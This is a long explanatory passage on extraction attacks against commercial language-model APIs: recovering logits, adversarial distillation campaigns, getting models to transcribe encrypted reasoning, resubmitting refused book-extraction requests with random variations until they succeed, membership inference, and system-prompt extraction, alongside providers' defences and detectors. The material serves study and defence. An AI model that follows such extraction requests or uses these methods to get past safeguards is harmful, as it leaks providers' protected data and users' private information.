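- If the relationships have changed too, the provider has retrained the last layer, probably along with the rest of the model.

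The relationships also identify a model. Finlayson and colleagues compared an answer from one saved version of Pythia-70M, a small open model, with versions saved at other points in its training. The answer fitted only the version that produced it. In principle, this could expose a company that sells somebody else's open model under its own name. But a company that retrained the model slightly would escape detection, so a match is much stronger evidence than a mismatch.

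### What providers restricted

OpenAI had already stopped customers in 2023 from combining two API features, one that repeated the prompt and one that reported log-probabilities. Used together, they had given the log-probability of every token in the prompt. Each feature remained available separately. The change removed one way for attackers to collect many answers with a single query, but it also removed a simple way for honest users to find the probability the model assigned to a text they had written.

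Carlini and colleagues told OpenAI, Google and other companies about their attack before publishing it. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive. The effect of such a change depends on which API features are left. The table shows how many queries each logit required in tests by Carlini and colleagues, and how many binary digits of the result were correct.

| What the customer can see and set | Queries per logit | Correct binary digits |
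|---|---|---|
| Five log-probabilities, any logit bias | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| One log-probability, logit bias of 0 or −1 only | 1 | 6.1 |
| Text only, any logit bias | 3.7 | 18.0 |

The second row shows that even very tight limits can leak information. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 60% and the attacker wants to find the probability of another token, which is 20%. Lowering the second token's logit by 1 raises the first token's probability to 68.7%. The attacker can calculate the second token's original probability from the size of that rise.

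In the third row, the attacker sees no probabilities. They raise a token's logit bias until the model just starts to choose that token, and the bias needed shows how far the token's logit was below the highest one. If a provider allows log-probabilities and logit bias but not both in the same query, the attacker has to use this method. Carlini and colleagues estimate that this makes the attack about ten times as expensive. That would raise the cost to about $120 for babbage and about $20,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

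Finlayson and colleagues object that a high price protects a model only until somebody pays it. The first attacker could publish the relationships between the logits. In the four-token example, anyone who knows these relationships can work out a whole answer from its first two logits. For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, this cuts the work for each new full answer about 24-fold. Full answers also help with other attacks, such as reconstructing hidden prompts.

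Removing logit bias would stop the attack, since in 2024 neither group knew how to recover the full set of logits without it. But developers use logit bias to block unwanted words, make a model follow a fixed format, and imitate some of the effects of fine-tuning. Replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens would still let them block words and keep some control over format. Carlini and colleagues also warn that other settings, such as the one that controls how randomly the model picks tokens, might leak the same information.

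Providers could instead keep the API unchanged and disguise the model's width, so customers lose nothing. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, look 1,024 wide by adding extra weights and feeding them random noise too weak to affect the text noticeably. Providers could also limit the number of logit-bias queries per prompt, but they would have to track queries across all accounts, and a limit based on the model's width would reveal that width.

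Zhou and colleagues' 2026 survey reports that providers restricted both log-probabilities and logit bias after these attacks, but it doesn't list what each API still offers. Anyone assessing a service has to check which of the two it allows, and whether it allows them together. Customers who want to audit the service also need this information, because the method Finlayson and colleagues propose for detecting a changed model depends on the same features as the attack.

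## How are a language model's abilities copied from its answers?

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. A company that wants its own model to write code as well as a rival's can use this method, with the rival's model as the teacher. Recovering the last layer of the rival's model wouldn't give the company a model that can write.

Many companies distil models with permission. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, gives the example of Black Forest Labs, which distilled its premium image generator into smaller models that anyone can download. OpenAI offers its customers tools for distillation. The industry calls unauthorised distillation "adversarial distillation". The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, warns that a student trained this way may gain the teacher's abilities without its safety measures.

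### From prompts to a trained student

Distillation through an API has four steps:

1. Collect prompts. The student's developer picks a skill, such as writing database queries, and gathers or generates thousands of tasks that require it.
2. Record the answers. A program sends each task to the teacher's API and stores the reply.
3. Filter. The developer discards refusals, duplicates and wrong answers. This is easiest for code and maths, because a program can run the code or check the result.
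4. Train. The student predicts the teacher's reply one token at a time, and the training program adjusts the student's parameters to make the teacher's tokens more likely.

The last step reduces a quantity called the loss:

loss = −(sum over the reply's tokens of log p)

Here p is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote. If the teacher wrote "oak" and the student gave "oak" a probability of 20%, that token adds 1.61 to the loss. Once training has raised the probability to 60%, it adds 0.51. The calculation doesn't use the teacher's probabilities, so a provider can't prevent distillation by no longer returning log-probabilities.

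The teacher can also score a student model's attempts at a task. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and training favours the attempts that score well. This requires many tasks and a way to score the attempts, and a strong teacher can provide both.

Reasoning traces usually teach a student model more than final answers do. If the prompt is "17 × 24", the answer "408" gives the student a number to imitate but no method. A trace might show the teacher model calculating 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, adding the two, and checking the total. A student that learns these steps can use them on other multiplications. Traces for harder tasks also show how the teacher chooses a tool or recovers from a mistake. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, adds that a trace can contain information missing from the final answer.

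### Does the student gain ability or only style?

Imitating a competitor's model looked less threatening after Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) published *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the models' answers, but targeted tests showed little improvement on tasks the training answers didn't cover. The imitating models had mostly learned ChatGPT's confident style. Imitation worked better for a narrow skill with plenty of examples, and starting from a stronger model helped more than adding imitation data.

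Those two exceptions describe the situation in 2026 quite well. The companies now accused of distillation already have strong models and, according to their accusers, concentrate on a few skills, such as coding.

OpenAI tested how much a student model gains from a teacher model's exact reasoning traces. It trained two copies of the same pretrained model on the teacher's work in coding and defensive cybersecurity. One copy learned from the exact traces, and the other from what a customer normally sees, which is the final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the teacher's tool use.

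According to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), a Spanish news report, the student with the exact traces usually did better on cybersecurity tests after the first round of training. After further reinforcement learning, it did better only when both students could use the largest amount of computation tested. With less computation, the other student did better.

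OpenAI concludes that protecting traces can limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. The second result weakens that conclusion, since a competitor that can afford further training may do nearly as well with the visible material, which every customer receives. The comparison also measures only what exact traces add, not how much the student without them had already learned from the visible material.

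### The accusations of February 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its language model, Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Developer | Exchanges | Share of the total | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
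| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | about 1% | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | about 21% | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | about 79% | Coding and tool use |

DeepSeek's share was small, but its requests were unusual. Some gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write the step-by-step reasoning that might have produced it. This generates new reasoning traces without revealing the hidden ones. Other requests had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, as a reward model does in reinforcement learning.

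Anthropic says it identified all three companies with high confidence from network addresses, details attached to the requests, and in some cases reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and linked Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's requests matched the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected almost half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

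Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so, it says, the developers used resellers with large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic closed an account, the network replaced it.

Other American companies made similar accusations. According to Maldonado's *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation*, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect training data. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate in April that Google had also released information about distillation by Chinese companies, but that Anthropic's report was the most detailed of the three.

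### Why limits on each account miss it

Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts average about 670 per account. At 20 requests a minute, the limit in OpenAI's example, an account could send that many in 34 minutes, and an honest business might easily send more in a day.

Two later campaigns were spread even more thinly. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* describes attempts in July 2026 to extract hidden reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* also covers ten days when, according to Anthropic, Moonshot passed its own customers' requests to Claude. The averages in the table come from dividing the reported totals.

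| Activity | Requests | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three campaigns against Anthropic, reported in February | over 16 million | about 24,000 | about 670 |
| Requests that Moonshot relayed to Anthropic over ten days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 56 |
| Extraction attempts at OpenAI on 24 and 25 July | 16,000 | over 4,000 | about 4 |

No sensible rate limit would stop a customer who sends four requests in two days. But the averages can hide large differences. Anthropic says Moonshot's earlier campaign used "hundreds" of accounts for 3.4 million exchanges. If "hundreds" means fewer than 1,000, each account sent more than 3,400 requests on average, about five times the overall average.

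Providers therefore look for features that accounts share. Anthropic found accounts that used the same payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. In Anthropic's example, a single prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning is unremarkable, but it becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations.

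In its July case, OpenAI used similar prompt patterns to trace the 4,000 users to a group of more than 15,000, and it disrupted the activity by 28 July. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that by November the company was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

### Why encrypting the reasoning was not enough

A language model often needs its earlier reasoning to continue a conversation. OpenAI and Anthropic send that reasoning to the customer's program as an encrypted block. The program returns the block with the next message, and the provider decrypts it for the model. The customer can't read the block, and the provider doesn't have to store it.

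An attacker can exploit this because the model can read the block and also follows the customer's instructions. The attacker can put different messages before the block and ask the model to print its contents. In the July campaign against OpenAI, the operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model there to transcribe it, without ever breaking the encryption.

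Independent researchers also found that they could give a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same provider, which wrote it out in plain text. According to Tom's Hardware, they tested this on services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July 2026. The attacks no longer worked after the providers acknowledged the researchers' report. The researchers' paper, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, confirms from outside the companies that this kind of theft was possible, but it can't show who was doing it.

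Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, explains the checks that the company has since added:

- The conversation must match. The API verifies that a block comes back with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it. If anything has changed, the API returns an error, unless the developer has chosen to have it discard the block and continue.
- The account must match. On several recent models, only the account that created a block, or one linked to it, can use it. This also makes it harder for distillers to move stored conversations to a new account after a ban.
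- The model must be suitable. Anthropic restricts the transfer of reasoning from advanced models to less capable ones with weaker safeguards.

Anthropic first applied the conversation check to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, because it saw the most abuse among new accounts. For two later models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, the check covers every account. OpenAI fixed the flaw that let someone holding another user's encrypted reasoning recover its contents. It also added checks that hold back streamed text that might expose reasoning.

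This can also cause problems for honest developers. If the furniture shop's program shortens the early messages of a long chat to save money, the API may now return an error. A program that adds reminders or changes the available tools partway through a chat can get the same error. Anthropic provides replacement features for these tasks, but developers have to rewrite their programs to use them. Discarding the reasoning avoids the error, but the model may then produce many more output tokens, which the customer pays for.

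In return, developers who leave the earlier conversation unchanged get cheaper and faster replies, because the service can reuse more of its cached work.

### Classifiers, bans and charges for blocked requests

Tying a trace to its conversation doesn't stop a customer from asking for the reasoning there. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* describes a range of attempts. One request asked the model to repeat its reasoning character by character, and one laboratory tested 12,000 requests, each with a different trick. Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier to recognise and block such requests. It also sets tighter usage limits for customers who persist, and has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours.

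Until 24 September, a distiller could test tricks on the classifier without paying for blocked requests. Anthropic then began charging for them in areas where it says the classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests. At a hypothetical price of one cent per request, testing 12,000 tricks would cost $120, which is trivial for a company training a large model, but millions of attempts would cost tens of thousands of dollars. CNN Chile also reports that the fraudulent networks use stolen payment methods, so the charges may fall on the people they were stolen from.

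A charge is also harder to justify when the classifier makes a mistake. Suppose that 100 out of a million requests are extraction attempts, and the classifier blocks all of them along with 0.1% of the rest. It then blocks about 1,000 harmless requests, so about 91% of the blocked requests come from honest customers. Anthropic reports a false positive rate below 0.1%, and the true share of extraction attempts may be higher than in this example, so the actual proportion may be lower. But a customer can't tell from the false positive rate alone how often the company charges the wrong people.

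### The companies' own results

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) says early evidence suggests that the company's new methods reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report, explains that this data consists of reasoning tokens, and that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer of them. Distillers who give up on reasoning tokens can still train on final answers, which any paying customer receives.

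KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that Anthropic measured the fall in extraction only on its own platform, so distillers may have moved to other providers rather than given up. The estimate would also leave out any extraction that Anthropic's detectors miss. Anthropic says it has not yet faced a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around the new defences.

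The company says the measures cost it significant revenue because it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. That makes it less likely that the company refused only a handful of suspicious customers, but it is not evidence that the company refused the right ones.

OpenAI instead measured the success rate of automated attacks in its own tests. OKDiario reports that these tests used six attacker models, which adapted their attempts to the system's responses.

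| Goal of the attack | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Recover reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Recover reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

Both the model and the safeguards differ in this comparison, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Even at a very low success rate, an attacker with many accounts could still obtain some traces. If the 0.2% rate applied to each request separately, 16,000 requests like July's would yield about 32 traces, compared with about 8,600 at the old rate. That would be too few to train a model, but an attacker who noticed which requests had worked could repeat the method until OpenAI blocked it.

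Both sets of figures come from the companies that built the defences. An outside tester could check a result like OpenAI's by attacking the service with permission, but checking Anthropic's would require access to its customers' traffic.

### Detecting extraction in a stream of queries

Researchers outside the providers have looked for methods that others can test. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, compare whole batches of queries instead of judging each one. Their detector converts every query into a list of numbers, so that queries with similar meanings have similar lists. It then calculates:

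score = average similarity within a harmless batch + average similarity within the new batch − 2 × average similarity between the two batches

Suppose harmless queries have an average similarity of 0.30 to each other. The score for two harmless batches is then about 0.30 + 0.30 − 0.60 = 0. Queries written to extract one skill might have an average similarity of 0.50 to each other and 0.28 to harmless ones. The score for a harmless batch and a batch of these queries is then 0.30 + 0.50 − 0.56 = 0.24.

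If the attacker's queries make up only part of the new batch, the score is multiplied by the square of their share. At 5%, the score in this example is about 0.24 × 0.05², or 0.0006, which chance differences between batches can easily hide.

The detector compares harmless batches with each other and sets its threshold above 95% of the resulting scores, so the provider needs no examples of attacks. Liu and colleagues tested their detector and two older methods on batches of 1,500 queries, using 14 combinations of attack and normal traffic. The attacks used medical questions, prompts about reading passages, or text from Wikipedia. The table shows how often each method raised an alarm.

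| Attacker's share of the batch | New detector | Mahalanobis distance | PRADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 0.3% | 14.2% | 7.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 70.5% | 18.9% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 83.2% | 25.4% |
| 25% | 100% | 91.9% | 58.2% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 77.8% |

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a query lies from the average of normal ones, allowing for how much normal queries vary. It caught more attacks at a 5% share but raised false alarms about 47 times as often as the new detector. Liu and colleagues also adapted PRADA, an extraction detector from 2019, to the same test.

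These are strong results for a simple method, but a commercial API would be harder to monitor. The average account in the February campaigns sent fewer than half the queries needed to fill one batch, so a provider would have to combine queries from multiple accounts. One campaign would probably make up much less than 5% of a large provider's total traffic. Grouping accounts by payment method or timing before running the detector would help by raising the attacker's share of the queries it checks.

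False alarms would also create work. A service with 15 million queries a day would have 10,000 batches and, at a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, about 30 false alarms. The detector doesn't identify which queries are suspicious, so someone would have to search all 1,500 queries in each flagged batch.

### Traps and traces that teach badly

A provider can also leave the attacker's account open but make the answers the attacker collects less useful. *Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) tries to lead attackers towards accurate but nearly useless information. For a medical service, this includes obsolete ideas such as humoral pathology, the theory that illness comes from an imbalance of bodily fluids. The paper's medical and financial traps each contain 1,500 such topics, and every topic leads to three others.

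The trap is meant for attackers who choose their next question from names in the previous answer. When a session looks suspicious, the service adds a sentence mentioning one of the useless topics. The attacker's program asks about that topic, receives an accurate answer that names more useless topics, and uses up its queries on them.

The service decides whom to trap by adding up a suspicion score:

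- Every query starts with 0.20.
- A query of at least eight tokens adds 0.15.
- Words such as "define", "explain" and "which" add up to 0.15.
- The length of the session adds 0.7 × queries so far ÷ the attacker's expected total, up to 0.35.

The trap opens when the score exceeds 0.6. If the expected total is 1,000 queries, an attacker whose questions earn all the points for length and wording reaches that level at query 143. A student who sends long questions without any of the suspect words also reaches it, at query 358, but would only get an odd extra sentence, which is a much milder mistake than banning them.

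An attacker can defeat this score by splitting the work across sessions. An attacker who sends 100 queries per session gets at most 0.07 for session length and a total score of at most 0.57. Dai and Dong acknowledge that splitting sessions delays the trap. The 2026 campaigns already spread their requests over thousands of accounts for other reasons.

In tests on medical, financial and legal questions, the trap reduced the agreement between the copy and the original by 6.2% on average, without making answers less accurate for legitimate users. The attackers had between 100 and 2,000 queries. This small reduction is weak evidence of how well the trap would work against a campaign with millions of queries, particularly if the attacker writes the prompts in advance and ignores names in the answers.

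*Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) describes a way to make a model's traces less useful for training a student model. The provider changes how the model picks its tokens so that it still solves the problem but the student learns less from the text. In a talk on the paper, the speaker reported that the students' accuracy fell from 62% to about 45% at a setting where the teacher solved 80% of problems.

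Most of the altered traces looked reasonable, but some contained strange insertions, such as computer codes in a problem about schoolchildren's money. The speaker expected attackers to be able to write filters that get around the defence. Customers who pay to read a model's reasoning might also dislike the insertions.

### Objections to the accusations

Outsiders can't check the most serious claims. Anthropic's February post describes the kinds of evidence it has and gives one approximate prompt, but includes no logs, account details or samples of the data Anthropic says the companies took. Publishing these could expose customers and help distillers avoid detection, but it would also let others judge whether Anthropic's "high confidence" is justified.

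OpenAI attributed a core group of accounts in the July campaign to people associated with Moonshot but could not tell whether all the operators worked together. Even a correct attribution shows only who collected the answers, not how much those answers improved a finished model. Moonshot denied in July that distillation had produced its Kimi K3 model. In October, Anthropic accused Zhipu, also called Z.ai, of trying to distil Claude while developing its GLM-5.3 model. Zhipu did not immediately respond to Reuters.

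Critics also accuse the American companies of hypocrisy. *distilling the arguments down*, an essay on AI and copyright, compares the companies' complaint to the one made by authors and publishers whose work the companies used without permission to build competing products. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* adds that distillation is standard practice and that using closed APIs for it has long been a grey area. Its examples include xAI, which distilled from OpenAI, and Nvidia, whose Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese open models.

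These objections weaken the claim that distillation is plain theft, but they don't make the reports of fake accounts less believable. The distinction also matters in law. Toner describes the campaigns as a breach of the companies' terms of service, which is a matter of contract. According to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, a trade-secret claim is very unlikely to succeed under current US law, but the use of false identities and other ways around access limits raises more serious legal questions.

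Distillers may also be able to get their data without sending suspicious queries. A reseller that passes real customers' questions to a model can keep the questions and answers. Lawfare (2026) calls these logs a by-product that feeds distillation in China. If a developer bought such logs, or paid legitimate users for their saved conversations, a detector of unusual traffic would not flag the queries because they came from ordinary use. A classifier could still keep hidden reasoning out of the logs.

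## What can answers reveal about training data and hidden instructions?

Distillers want a model's abilities. Other attackers want to know what data the provider trained it on, or what a developer has told it in private. They may be asking any of three questions:

- Was this record in the training data? The attacker already has the record. Researchers call this attack membership inference.
- What does the record say? In training-data extraction, the attacker gets the model to output text that it learned in training.
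- What did the developer tell the model? Researchers call recovering these instructions system-prompt extraction.

### Testing whether a record was in the training data

*Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model trained on the records of patients with a particular disease. Anyone who learns that a patient's record was in the training data also learns that the patient has the disease.

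The attack works because models often behave differently on records they trained on. An overfitted model has learned details of its training records that don't help with new ones. It might be 99% confident about a record from its training data and only 70% confident about a similar new one. An attacker who sees one answer doesn't know which level of confidence is normal, so Shokri and colleagues compare it with the answers of "shadow models", which the attacker trains to behave like the target:

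1. Collect records similar to the target's training data.
2. Train several shadow models on different selections of these records, using the same commercial service as the target's owner.
3. Query each shadow model with records it trained on and an equal number it has never seen. Label its answers "in" or "out".
4. Train a classifier to tell "in" answers from "out" answers by their confidence scores.
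5. Query the target with the record in question and run the classifier on its answer.

The researchers tested this on Google's and Amazon's prediction services. They trained models on the purchase histories of 10,000 shoppers to sort people into 100 shopping styles. Half of the records they tested came from the training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. For the median shopping style, 94% of the records that the attack identified as training data on Google's service were identified correctly, compared with 74% on Amazon's service with its default settings. The attack found almost all the training records on both services.

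The even split makes the attack look more precise than it would be in many real cases. Across all shopping styles, the attack on Google's model found 99.4% of training records, and 93.5% of the records it flagged were training data, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 7% of the other records. If an attacker tested 10,000 people and only 100 were in the training data, the attack would flag 99 of them but also about 680 others, so only about 13% of the people it flagged would be in the training data.

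An attacker without suitable records can generate them by changing random inputs until the target model classifies them confidently. This took an average of 156 queries per record, or about 4.7 million for the 30,000 records that Shokri and colleagues generated. At $0.50 per 1,000 queries, the Google price that Tramèr and colleagues quoted, those queries would cost about $2,300. When the attack identified a record as training data, it was still right about 90% of the time, but it found only 53% of the training records.

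### Overfitting and the number of labels

The table compares models that Google's service trained for different tasks. A large gap between accuracy on training records and on new records is a sign of overfitting.

| Task | Labels | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Share of accusations that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 2 | 84.8% | 84.2% | 50.3% |
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 98.4% | 92.8% | 51.7% |
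| Shopping style | 10 | 99.9% | 86.6% | 55.0% |
| Shopping style | 50 | 100% | 69.3% | 86.0% |
| Shopping style | 100 | 99.9% | 65.9% | 93.5% |
| Places visited | 30 | 100% | 67.3% | 67.8% |

The attack did no better than guessing on the income model, which was equally accurate on old and new records. But overfitting doesn't fully explain the attack's success. The last two models in the table have almost the same accuracy gap, yet the attack did much better on one of them. Shokri and colleagues also found that Amazon's shopping model had a larger gap than Google's but leaked less. They suggest that the type of model matters, and that more labels give the attacker more information in each answer.

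Withholding confidence scores does not always stop an attacker from detecting training data. *Privacy in Deep Learning* (2020) describes an attack by Song and Shmatikov that uses no scores and needs only a few queries to detect whether someone's texts were in a model's training data. Scores do make detection easy. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) cites evidence that an attacker can skip the shadow models, treat any high-confidence answer as a sign of training data, and do nearly as well.

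Membership inference has worked much less well on the pretraining data of large language models, the text used in the first stage of training. Zhou and colleagues cite a large evaluation in which the tests barely beat guessing. Many earlier successes came from other differences between the training texts and the comparison texts. For example, if all the training texts date from 2020 and all the comparison texts from 2024, a test can separate them by topic without detecting whether the model was trained on them.

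A single document has little influence in pretraining, where the model may process trillions of words only once or twice. A company that fine-tunes a model on a few hundred customer chats usually trains on them several times, and many of the chats may repeat the same sentences. Zhou and colleagues therefore consider fine-tuning data more exposed than pretraining data, though they don't measure the difference.

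### Recovering the text itself

Language models memorise some of their training text, and they memorise more of it when the model is larger or the text appears many times. Training a model to behave as a helpful assistant makes it less likely to recite this text but doesn't erase it. Zhou and colleagues report that in 2023 Nasr and colleagues found an attack that made ChatGPT output training text at about 150 times its normal rate. The increase is a sign of how much memorised text the assistant training had concealed, but not of how often ordinary users would see it.

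In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied immediately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers resubmitted the first request with random changes until one version worked.

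Outsiders can't check a provider's training data, so they have to rule out coincidence when a model's output matches a known text. Nasr and colleagues had counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens, or about 38 words. Ahmed and colleagues allowed small differences but required longer passages. Their program found runs of words that matched the book, joined runs separated by no more than two words, and dropped any result shorter than 20 words. It then joined passages across gaps of up to ten words and dropped any shorter than 100 words. The table shows how much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* remained after these steps.

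| Model | Versions of the first request | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 1 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter. The table can't be used to rank the models, because each row is a single run and the settings differed between models. *Harry Potter* was an extreme case. Most experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, although Claude produced four books almost in full, two of them still in copyright. The researchers had mostly picked books that an open model was already known to have memorised. Famous books have many copies online, so these results are weak evidence about whether a private email that appears once could be recovered.

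Ahmed and colleagues told the four providers about their results on 9 September 2025. When they checked 90 days later, the method still worked on some of the systems. Their results may also matter in court. In two US copyright cases, judges found that training a language model can be fair use, but noted that the plaintiffs had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their work. A German court has ruled that both the output and the memorised text inside a model can infringe copyright, but the ruling is under appeal.

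### Measuring the risk in queries

A model that doesn't produce a passage on the first try may produce it on the thousandth. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) therefore measures extraction risk by the number of queries an attacker needs. A service is "(l, b)-inextractable" if extracting any protected passage of at least l tokens takes at least 2^b queries on average. If b is 10, for example, even the easiest passage takes at least 1,024 queries on average.

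To estimate b, an auditor runs the protected text through the model and records the rank of each correct token, meaning its place in the model's list of likely next tokens. Many APIs let customers restrict the model to its top few choices and raise the "temperature", which makes those choices more equally likely. If the correct token ranks fourth, an attacker can restrict the model to four choices and raise the temperature until each has a chance of about one in four. With the best settings at every step, the chance of getting the whole passage is at most:

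1/r₁ × 1/r₂ × … × 1/rₗ

Here r₁ is the rank of the first correct token, r₂ is the rank of the second, and so on. Liu and colleagues assume that attackers can do this only for tokens whose probabilities the API returns. For other tokens, they use the model's own probability.

Suppose the correct tokens in a four-token passage rank 1, 1, 2 and 4, with probabilities of 90%, 80%, 30% and 5%. The more probabilities the API returns, the easier the passage is to extract.

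| Token probabilities returned | Chance per query | Average queries needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.05 = 1.08% | 93 |
| Top 1 | 1 × 1 × 0.3 × 0.05 = 1.5% | 67 |
| Top 2 | 1 × 1 × 1/2 × 0.05 = 2.5% | 40 |
| Top 20 | 1 × 1 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 12.5% | 8 |

Liu and colleagues report that the GPT-4 and Gemini APIs returned up to 20 probabilities per token, Azure OpenAI's API returned five, and the GPT-5 and Claude APIs returned none.

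The researchers tested the measure on open models, not live APIs. For Llama 3.1 8B, an attacker with 2³² queries (about 4 billion) could extract 20% of a test set of book passages. Further training to follow instructions and avoid copying text reduced this to 0.4%. Limiting the number of probabilities as well reduced it to 0.03%.

These figures assume a worst-case attacker who knows the rank of every correct token and has all the text before the passage, which Liu and colleagues admit is unrealistic. A provider can use the measure to compare defences, but not to predict how many queries a real attacker would need.

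An attacker who will accept any protected passage has an easier task than one who wants a particular passage. With about a million (2²⁰) passages to protect, a b of 32 for each guarantees a b of only 12 for the whole collection, or about 4,000 (2¹²) queries.

### Why a failed membership test proves little

Liu and colleagues prove that a model can output its training text even when membership inference gives weak results, which providers and researchers often treat as evidence that it won't. Membership inference depends on how much a record changed the model, while extraction depends on how likely the model is to produce the text, whatever the reason.

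Suppose a model would produce a standard legal notice in 40% of attempts even if the provider had left one email containing it out of the training data. Including the email barely changes that rate, so a membership test on the email fails, but anyone can extract the notice. Now suppose that training on a private message raises the chance of producing it from one in a trillion to one in a billion. A sensitive test might detect the thousandfold increase, but an attacker would still need about a billion queries to extract the message.

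This may also explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether the two risks are correlated. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, membership tests that used the model's raw confidence tracked extraction risk fairly well, but tests that adjusted for how predictable the text was tracked it less well.

### Protecting the training data

Models memorise repeated text more, so providers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicates before training, which is called deduplication. But Liu and colleagues found that repetitive form letters and unusual passages with few plausible continuations were especially easy to extract. They warn that removing near-duplicates too aggressively may make the remaining texts more distinctive, which could raise the worst-case risk. They infer this from the kinds of text that leaked and did not test it on a deduplicated model.

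An output filter can block replies that match protected text. Ahmed and colleagues got past such filters partly by asking for short replies. A stricter filter would catch more copying but also block more legitimate quotations. If a filter blocks only text from the training data, each block confirms that the text was in that data. Zhou and colleagues cite research showing that both filters and deduplication can leak information in ways that a privacy guarantee for the model alone does not cover.

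Differential privacy provides such a guarantee by limiting how much any one record can affect the trained model. A training method T is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results:

Pr[T(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[T(D′) is in S] + δ

A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. The δ term is a very small allowance for cases that break the limit. If ε is 1 and we ignore δ, adding a record can make any result at most 2.72 times as likely. If ε is 8, the limit is about 3,000 times. To meet the guarantee, the training program usually caps the influence of each example and adds random noise to each update. The noise makes the model less accurate, especially on rare cases, and capping each example separately slows training.

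Differential privacy limits membership inference directly but does less against extraction. With an ε of 1, a message that the model would otherwise produce once in a million attempts can become at most 2.72 times as likely. The model would still produce the legal notice about 40% of the time. The guarantee also weakens when several records contain the same text, so with ten copies the limit rises from 2.72 to 2.72¹⁰, or about 22,000. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on company emails with differential privacy, they could extract less of the text. Making ε smaller gave only limited further protection, especially for passages of ten tokens.

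### Recovering the system prompt

Unlike the training data, the system prompt is part of every request, so the model always has the text. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a program that tries different ways of asking for the prompt and learns which ones work on each model. In January 2026 they ran it on 41 commercial models, with up to 20 attempts per model. They reported success on all of them, including 33 that needed only one request.

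The researchers reached that 100% by counting an extraction as successful if repeated attempts gave similar answers, because they didn't know most of the real prompts. Only one model, Grok, gave what they classed as a verbatim prompt. About 29% of the models described specific rules in detail, and 68% gave little more than a basic identity and general guidelines. A model could give such general answers consistently without revealing any hidden text. Eleven models also named the wrong company as their developer, and six of those kept doing so, which shows that a consistent answer can still be false.

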